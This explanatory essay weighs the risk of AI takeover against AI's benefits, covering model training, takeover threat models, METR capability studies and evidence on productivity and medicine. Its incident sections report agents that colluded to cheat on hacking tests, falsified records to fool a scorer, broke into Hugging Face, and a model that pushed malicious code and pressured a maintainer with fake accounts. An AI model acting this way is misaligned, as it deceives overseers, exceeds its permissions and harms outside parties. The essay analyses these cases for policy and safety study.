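# Can International Cooperation Keep Advanced AI from Taking Control While Its Benefits Are Pursued?

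## What would AI taking control mean, and why might preventing it cost benefits?

An AI takeover is an outcome in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain lasting power over human affairs against people's will, so that people can no longer correct or stop them. This has not happened, but many AI researchers and the heads of several companies that build the most capable systems think it could. Developing AI more slowly, or pausing increases in its capability, might prevent a takeover, but would also delay any benefits from more capable systems, such as medical advances and economic growth. A single country that held back would achieve little if its rivals continued. Proposals for preventing a takeover therefore tend to be proposals for an international agreement.

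### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind the best-known chatbots. It consists mostly of weights, a very large collection of numbers that determine what output follows from a given input. The weights start out random, and an automatic procedure adjusts them, so nobody picks them by hand. The procedure feeds the model the beginning of a passage of text, compares the model's prediction of what comes next with the real continuation, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After the procedure has run over trillions of words, developers refine the model in post-training, for example by setting it problems and reinforcing whatever led to high-scoring answers. Developers increasingly seek gains from post-training, according to heise online's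 *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the International AI Safety Report, in which scientists review the state of general-purpose AI.

All of that is training. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a job is inference. Both use compute, the computing power that comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Engineers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in the United States, put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Computing capacity is often measured in "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100 chip, which can sustain about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on this kind of work.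 One H100 would need about 250 years for such a run, and a thousand would need about three months. At the 2025 price Scher and colleagues give, roughly $500,000 for sixteen, a thousand chips would cost about $31 million. Few organisations can assemble that much hardware unnoticed, which is why the MIRI proposal starts with chips. However, capability also depends on algorithms, and improvements in these let developers get a more capable model from the same number of FLOP each year.

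In an ordinary program, an engineer writes down what the program should do, and when it goes wrong someone can find the faulty line and change it. A frontier model has hundreds of billions of weights, sometimes trillions, and no line that states its goal. Researchers can sometimes identify a pattern in the weights associated with a particular kind of input or output, and switch it on. But as Scher and colleagues point out, most of the model remains opaque, and nobody can set a goal by adjusting the weights by hand.

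Developers can choose which behaviour to reward, but different goals can produce the same behaviour throughout training. For example, a model learning to write software might score well whenever its program passes a set of tests. It might learn to aim at writing correct programs or at passing tests. The two goals will lead to similar scores until the model meets a test that it can pass by cheating.

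Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers and users intend. A misaligned system pursues other goals. A system pursues a goal if it keeps choosing actions that lead towards it and finds another way when one is blocked. This doesn't imply that the system has feelings or consciousness.

### From a capable agent to a takeover

Most AI is in no position to take over anything. Narrow AI, meaning a system for one kind of task such as forecasting weather or predicting protein structures, has no way of acting outside that task. The concern is with general-purpose models that work as agents: given a job, they plan it, use other software, check the results and carry on for hours without a person stepping in. Beyond today's agents lies superintelligence, AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. (Since September 2026 the US administration has used "Super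 Intelligence" as a name for all AI, which is a far wider thing.)

A takeover would begin with AI agents that can complete long, difficult projects, and with some of them pursuing a goal their developers never intended. The developers might not notice, because a capable system whose goal conflicts with theirs could have a better chance of achieving it by behaving well until they can no longer stop it.

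Such agents would then need resources, and people would supply many of them, because an agent without access to accounts, code and servers is not much use to a business. Agents might get the rest on their own. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, has described "self-sovereign" agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). An agent that could do this would no longer depend on the company that built it.

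The sequence ends when people can no longer correct the AI. Today a developer who dislikes what a model does can retrain or withdraw it. That becomes hard once copies run on machines the developer does not control, and harder if those copies are better than people at finding security flaws or persuading others to leave them running.

The usual argument is that an AI system might resist being switched off even without a survival instinct, because a system pursuing a goal will achieve less of it if someone shuts it down or retrains it towards something else. Avoiding shutdown therefore helps with almost any goal. The computer scientist Yann LeCun disagrees, arguing that superintelligent machines would have no drive to preserve themselves unless people programmed one in. Much depends on how persistently future systems pursue their goals. The usual argument has little force for a system that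 completes one request and stops, and more for an agent with several months to reach a target and wide freedom in how to reach it.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research faster, could speed all this up. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965 and called the result an "intelligence explosion". Scher and colleagues think such a loop might lead to substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. People would then have little time between the first sign of a misaligned system and the point when they could no longer correct it. They would also be relying on systems whose own goals were in doubt to do much of the research.

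A takeover requires every link in this chain, so neither a misaligned system that cannot acquire resources nor a very capable one that does what its developers intend poses this threat. A takeover could also be gradual. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes abrupt catastrophes from "accumulative" ones, in which a series of disruptions wears down a society's ability to recover. People might survive a takeover, but Scher and colleagues consider extinction plausible, either because the AI systems remove humans who could build competitors or because they pursue goals that are incompatible with human survival.

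Takeover differs from two other dangers of advanced AI, misuse and concentration of power, because the AI rather than a person ends up in control. When a terrorist uses a model to design a virus, or a criminal uses one to break into a bank, the AI is doing what a person wants. The same is true when a government uses AI for mass surveillance and propaganda to concentrate power in a few hands. Aligning AI with its user's intentions does not protect against these dangers, since an obedient system is more useful as a weapon. The International AI Safety Report also separates these categories. According to a summary by the IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, the report lists possible loss of control under malfunctions, and cyberattacks and biological weapons under malicious use.

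The distinction matters for policy because a measure against one danger can worsen another. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would open some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think it would open fewer than the present course does. They prioritize preventing AI takeover because they think humanity could probably survive the other catastrophes but would have no second chance after a takeover.

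### The same abilities on both sides

An AI system that could run a drug-discovery programme would need to plan over long periods, write software, master unfamiliar fields quickly and work with little supervision. It would need much the same abilities to escape its developers' control. Developers have no known way to train a system in the research ability without the planning ability, and this is the root of the conflict between safety and benefits. According to heise online, the International AI Safety Report considers the usefulness and risk of general-purpose AI closely intertwined.

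In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and a biologist by training, writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He also writes that his father died of an illness for which a cure arrived a few years later. Because Amodei's company sells AI, his forecast is better evidence of what he thinks is at stake than of what will happen. But his father's death does show the harm a delay can do. In a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he traces the benefits and the risks of AI to the same "power of cognition" and adds that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it.

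A limit on general capabilities would therefore hold back some benefits along with the danger, though it is harder to say how much benefit would be lost. People could still use existing models, so they would lose only what later, better models would have added. Narrow AI might supply part of that. The loss to medicine, for example, would be small if specialised tools can produce most new medicines, but large if producing them requires something like an artificial scientist. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal would forgo beneficial capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

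### Halt, pace or press ahead

The idea of deliberately slowing AI reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, 31,810 by the institute's count, asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, who would use the time to write shared safety rules audited by outsiders. If the companies did not act quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. No pause followed. Some critics thought the letter was alarmist and distracted from harms AI was already doing, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought six months was far too short.

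In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agreed that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported going ahead. It named no fixed period and no existing model. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI; Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist; and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. They did not all interpret it the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it less a ban than a demand for adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Others wanted companies to build controllable tools for health, energy and education instead of superintelligence.

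In 2026, people building the technology joined the call. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help create ways to slow down if necessary (Fortune, 2026). On 12 September, after agents at OpenAI had broken into another company's systems, Amodei called for a slower pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*).

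People who agree that AI is moving too fast can still favor quite different policies. MIRI's researchers want a halt, meaning an agreement to stop making AI more capable but keep existing systems in use. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence and that finding out may take decades, so development should wait until then.

Amodei wants pacing, in which capabilities keep advancing, but only as fast as safety work and outside checks allow. He thinks the 2023 pause would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous behaviour. Studying them for this, he writes, would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology. Today's models do show such behaviour, and he believes another year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk. He also fears that if careful developers stopped,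 authoritarian governments would end up with the technology. He and MIRI disagree largely about whether researchers can make enough progress on alignment in a year or two while models keep improving, or need far longer with frontier development halted.

President Trump would press ahead with AI development. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that when he was asked about a slowdown on 13 September, he replied that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that some regulation was needed, but said that unnamed "negative forces" were raising "things that won't happen". His answer combines doubt about the danger with fear of losing a race. An agreement that also bound China could ease that fear. It would not persuade people who think the danger is imaginary, so the case to them has to rest on the evidence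 that AI could take control.

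## How strong is the evidence that advanced AI could take control?

The argument that AI could take control has four premises, and the evidence for some of them is much better than for others:

1. Developers will build AI agents that carry out long, difficult projects, including AI research, at least as well as skilled people do.
2. Some of these agents will pursue goals that their developers did not intend, and the developers will not correct them in time.
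3. Pursuing those goals will lead the agents to gather resources and avoid correction.
4. People will try to stop them and fail.

Each premise depends on the earlier ones, so modest disagreements about each can produce a large disagreement about the chance of a takeover. If every premise has a 70% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance of a takeover is about 24%, but at 30% each it is below 1%. There has been no past takeover that could settle the question, but researchers can measure how capable AI agents are and study cases in which agents have misbehaved.

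### How capable AI agents have become

METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models, produces the best-known measure of how long a task AI agents can complete. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. Models rarely fail at tasks that take a person a few minutes, and fail more often as the tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

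By one estimate, the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. Between 2019 and 2025 it doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026). The faster rate raises annual growth from roughly threefold to tenfold.

The 27 hours measure how difficult a task is. They do not mean that a model works for 27 hours or can stand in for an employee for three days, and a model fails half the tasks whose difficulty matches its horizon. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the habit of posting the graph as a sign that AI will soon replace much of the white-collar workforce.

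The measure also favours work with a checkable result, which developers can most easily train models to do. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, also found that progress has sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and perhaps less elsewhere. A takeover would presumably require a good deal of judgement, such as knowing whom to deceive and when. Breaking into computer systems, though, is closer to what models do best, because it is usually clear at once whether an attempt has worked.

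### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Capability could rise faster than these trends suggest if AI does more of the research, so METR studied Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, studying internal data on model performance, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR, which took no payment for the work, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

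METR estimates that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a scale combining many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

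METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is more confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

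Some forecasters still reacted strongly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's figures that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly meaning AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI, in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Before METR's estimate, the most bullish of them gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation, though he acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck.

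An intelligence explosion would require each improvement in the models to bring the next one sooner, even as the remaining problems get harder. Doubling the pace of research once would not be enough. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but it had about a year of data from one company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. It also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

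### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case of agents pursuing a goal their developer did not intend began in July 2026, when OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". The instructions forbid getting the flag any other way. However, ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks cannot be completed in the intended way, which they had not planned.

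OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through an internal system and set up a message board. Over several days they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, most of them about how to cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators, from METR and the safety research group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI with access to about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had turned off its filters against hacking for the test.

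*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had a cheat that would produce the flag for any task. They could have submitted the flags and received full marks. But they had wrongly concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had cheated, so they looked for ways to fool it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 gave this as a reason, and 89 were also looking for solutions or other agents' attempts. The investigators took these motives from the reasoning that models write out as they work, which may not include everything that influences their behaviour.

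The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, calling it social engineering. But Wijk and colleagues found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did. At least 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. The falsified entries the investigators found were small tests aimed at the imaginary scorer, not at people.

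The damage was limited. Agents got into some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and obtained several credentials for its services, but the company found no tampering with its public models and data, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Most of the 17,600 actions in the attack failed (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI and locked the agents out on 13 July. When it announced the attack three days later, it still did not know whose agents they were. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems only on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI had already had some warning, because agents had obtained administrator access to one of its internal systems in June and caused an outage there on 4 July. It investigated, reset the system and restarted its experiments on 7 July.

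Wijk and colleagues had far more material than they could read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught some errors and expect they missed others. I trust the broad picture more than any single percentage, because the investigators checked the message board against the transcripts and Hugging Face independently described the break-in.

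### A second incident, and many smaller ones

In July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The model also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The test gave the model internet access, and safeguards against hacking were off. The institute said in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted.

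The institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test, but the model was no less likely to attack. When researchers asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful, so a failure to recognise the harm seems a poor explanation for its behaviour. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were in a test, so it is hard to tell how much their behaviour had improved.

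METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Together they are strong evidence that current training methods produce agents that sometimes pursue goals their developers did not intend. They are weaker evidence about whether developers will learn to correct this before agents become much more capable. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security alone will be enough.

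### Would such agents seek power, and could they keep it?

The agents at OpenAI gathered things that would help with almost any goal, such as credentials, internet access and control of a computer outside the company. But they gathered them for a narrow purpose, and the investigators described no plan to gain lasting power over people. The agents also did not put their own survival first. Some gave up their chance of passing, or ended their own runs, to get information for the others.

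This does not fit neatly with the usual argument that agents will resist shutdown. Here many agents were working towards a shared goal, and one of them could sometimes help by stopping. This willingness to stop may be more worrying than self-preservation, because shutting down one copy of a model does little to stop the rest if the copies will make sacrifices for one another.

There is hardly any evidence on whether agents could hold on to power while people fought back. Hugging Face shut out its attackers, but by then many of the agents had already stopped. A large group, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators do not know why. In any case, a company can end a break-in by revoking some credentials and rebuilding its servers, whereas agents trying to take control of human affairs would have to keep overcoming governments, armies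 and the people who run the power stations.

### What experts think

When direct evidence is thin, people often turn to surveys of experts. In the most widely quoted one, from 2023, the research group AI Impacts contacted people who had published at six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 replied, about 15% of those invited. Among respondents, 38% gave at least a 10% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as an example. Most still thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

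The answers changed with the wording. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. A different group, asked only about cases where this resulted from people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%, even though the narrower event cannot be more likely than the wider one. Similarly, respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not expect all occupations to be fully automatable until 2116.

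A smaller survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), helps explain why experts disagree. It found two camps, one that regards AI as a controllable tool and another that regards it as an uncontrollable agent. Overall, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. The experts least familiar with such ideas were also the least worried. They might worry more if they knew the arguments, or they might have ignored the arguments because they found the subject implausible.

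People who build AI are not necessarily good at predicting its effects on society, and nobody has a record of forecasting takeovers. People with a good record on other questions tend to give lower numbers. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) found that such "superforecasters" put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, against 3% for specialists. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap. But both groups also thought AI was very unlikely to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. I think the surveys reliably show that concern about catastrophe is common among AI researchers, but are poor evidence for any particular probability.

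### The case against

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the fullest sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, much as electricity did, because businesses and public bodies are slow to adopt a technology and reorganise around it, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also argue that a system can be very good at solving problems and still have little power to change the world, because people decide what it may do. In their view, even a very capable AI might not be much better than trained people at predicting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests, since there may be limits to how well those tasks can be done at any level of intelligence.

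Narayanan and Kapoor object that stories of takeover by misaligned AI leave out the earlier stage in which a system has to prove reliable in less important work before anyone gives it control over something important. They argue that a system that pursues its instructions in absurd or harmful ways will fail at that stage. Rather than rely on alignment alone, they also want developers to use the ordinary tools of safety engineering, including audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and strict limits on what each system can access.

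The incidents of July 2026 give some support to both sides. OpenAI's agents were already running inside the company that built them, so the slow spread of AI through the economy did not delay their use. Separating agents from one another is also the kind of ordinary control that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and it failed. They could fairly answer that OpenAI applied it badly and that Hugging Face's monitoring worked. Their point about earning trust is harder to defend if a system can tell when it is being tested, since it could then behave well until the stakes are real.

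Yann LeCun has long argued that language models lack an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory and a real ability to plan, so making them bigger will not produce human-level intelligence. In 2024 he wrote that researchers should not worry urgently about controlling a system smarter than people until they had a hint of a design for one smarter than a house cat. He expects future AI to have a different design, with built-in objectives and guardrails, and expects engineers to make it safe through gradual improvement, as they did with jet engines.

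METR's measurements do not refute LeCun, because his comparison with the cat was about dealing with the physical world. But an agent running in data centres could do a lot of harm without understanding the physical world as a cat does. His proposed guardrails give little reassurance about today's models, because nobody can write those models' goals in by hand. The comparison with jet engines holds only if people can learn from each failure and try again, which a takeover would prevent.

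Other critics see the warnings as self-serving. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, said in 2023 that large companies were stirring up fear of extinction to get rules that would hold back open-source competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A company that warns its product may be too powerful to control is also telling investors that the product is powerful, and Anthropic has recently sold shares to the public.

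This is a good reason to discount what the heads of AI companies say about their own products, but a weaker reason to dismiss the danger, because many people who warn of it do not stand to gain in this way. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and Hugging Face described an attack by autonomous agents before anyone had connected the attack with OpenAI. The criticism has more force where researchers depend on the companies for access. METR could study Anthropic and OpenAI only on terms the companies accepted, and both could remove information from what it published.

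### From these agents to more capable ones

The July incidents may exaggerate the danger from future systems. OpenAI says it was testing its models in settings unlike those in which customers use them. Developers can fix broken tasks, separate their agents properly and train models on what went wrong. If alignment methods improve along with capabilities, a more capable agent might understand better what its developers want and be more inclined to do it.

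But a more capable agent might also have avoided the mistake that led to the attack. The agents searched for information about a check that OpenAI had never put in place. A better-informed agent could have submitted the forged flag and received full marks without attacking Hugging Face, but it would still have preferred a good score to doing the task properly. Greater capability could therefore make visible incidents rarer without making agents better aligned. It could also make agents better at hiding their actions from people, which the agents in July seldom tried to do.

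To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to know how training produced the behaviour, a question that OpenAI's agreement with the investigators did not cover. METR now wants AI companies to record such incidents systematically and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones.

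## How large are AI's benefits so far?

AI has brought measurable gains in customer support, breast cancer screening and weather forecasting. In drug development and materials science, it has mostly produced candidates, and researchers are still finding out how many are useful. The measured gains are much smaller than those forecast by the heads of AI companies, but the forecasts are about more capable systems than the ones studied.

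### Productivity at work

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), one of the largest field studies of AI at work, examined customer support workers at a software company. An assistant running on an early OpenAI language model followed each customer chat and suggested replies, which the worker could use, edit or ignore. The company gave workers the assistant at different times, so the study could compare those who had it with those still waiting. Across 5,172 workers, the assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced and skilled became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly.

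The assistant was trained on past chats, including those of the best workers, so it may have passed their methods on to beginners. That would explain why the best workers gained so little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found evidence that workers learned from the assistant and that their English became more fluent.

Programmers' output is harder to count than resolved support issues. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2024) combined three experiments in which Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company gave randomly chosen developers a tool that suggests the next lines of code. Across 4,867 developers, those with the tool completed about 26% more tasks. But a developer can complete more tasks by splitting the same work into smaller pieces, and AI makes that easier.

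In early 2025, METR measured how AI affected the time 16 programmers took to complete tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. They expected AI to cut the time by 24%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but afterwards the programmers still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

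The result became famous, but it came from programmers who knew their code extremely well, using the much weaker AI of early 2025. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% for the original group and 4% for the new one, though both confidence intervals included zero.

METR doubts these figures too, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do unaided. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Since AI helps most with tasks like these, METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than the one it measured. It had also cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have worsened the selection bias,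 and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

People's own estimates are far higher. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) thought AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold a year later. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been. The survey is reasonable evidence that AI has become more useful to these workers, but weak evidence that it has doubled the value of their work.

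### From single tasks to the whole economy

The time AI saves workers may not show up in economic statistics for a long time. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time, but two years after ChatGPT's release, the records showed no effect on earnings or hours. The study ruled out an average effect larger than 1%.

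The economist Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), produced the best-known low estimate for the whole economy in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of economic activity that AI would affect by the average cost saving there. He assumed that AI could help with about 20% of tasks, and that companies would find it profitable to use in 23% of those within ten years. In these tasks AI would cut labour costs by 27%, the average from two early experiments, one of them the customer support study. Labour makes up only a little over half of costs, so the total saving would be about 14.4%:

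0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

Acemoglu first estimated that AI would raise productivity by 0.66% over a decade, or less than 0.07% a year. He then lowered the estimate to at most 0.53%, reasoning that the early experiments covered easy tasks and that AI would help less with hard ones.

At the high end, Briggs and Kodnani of Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth over ten years. This is more than twenty times Acemoglu's annual figure, though the two define productivity differently. Much of the gap comes from the inputs used. When Aghion and Bunel put other published estimates into Acemoglu's formula in *AI and Growth* (2024), they got results from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68.

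Some of Acemoglu's inputs now look low. His 23% adoption rate came from a study of computer vision, which often needs expensive custom systems, while a chatbot subscription costs far less. His 27% saving came from tools much weaker than the agents of 2026. Doubling the share of tasks AI can help with, the share of those tasks where companies adopt it, and the saving on each would make the gain eight times as large, or about 5.3% over the decade. That would be substantial, but well short of an economic transformation.

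The highest estimates assume instead that AI will do research and eventually almost all other work. Acemoglu left out new scientific discoveries because he did not expect AI to bring many within ten years. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) considered an economy in which AI can replace people at nearly every task. Such an economy could use its output to make more chips, which would add more AI workers, and it might grow by 30% a year or more. The usual objection is that the tasks AI cannot do will hold up the rest. For example, a factory that designs products instantly still has to wait for permits, machines and raw materials. Growth that fast would also require roughly the kind of AI that people fear could take control.

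### Health care

Some of the best evidence of AI's benefits in medicine comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI marking suspicious areas. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this method or the usual one between April 2021 and December 2022.

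The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed within two years or before the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer cancers with AI to 18% more, so the difference could easily be due to chance, though some summaries, including Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), presented it as a 12% reduction. The researchers had set out to show only that AI was not more than 20% worse, and the result met that standard.

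Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and gave no more false alarms. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0 and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. Finding cancers that would never have caused trouble can do harm, but most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the panel took this as a sign of real benefit.

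The trial covered one country, one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists. It has not shown whether fewer women die, and finding out would take many more years. The best-established benefit so far is therefore the saving in radiologists' time, which is important where there are too few of them.

The review *Augmentation or erosion* lists colonoscopy and breast screening as the fields with the strongest evidence from randomised trials. In colonoscopy, AI marks possible growths on the live video, but doctors may come to depend on it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so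 something else may have changed at the same time, but it suggests that a hospital could lose some of the benefit whenever the AI is unavailable.

**Protein structures.** AI's best-known scientific success is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which can take months or years to find by experiment. AlphaFold compares the chain with related ones from many species to find positions that tend to change together during evolution, since these probably touch in the folded protein. It learned to predict the whole shape from such clues and from about 170,000 known structures.

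In a 2020 contest, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 typically predicted the position of a protein's backbone to within about the width of an atom. DeepMind has since published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and two of its scientists shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A later version also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including drugs.

AlphaFold seems to have had a real effect on research. The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, estimated in 2025 that scientists who used it submitted over 40% more new experimental protein structures than comparable scientists who did not, though the users may already have been more ambitious. The effect on patients is harder to see. A structure can show chemists where a drug might attach to a protein, but they still need to know whether changing that protein would help patients.

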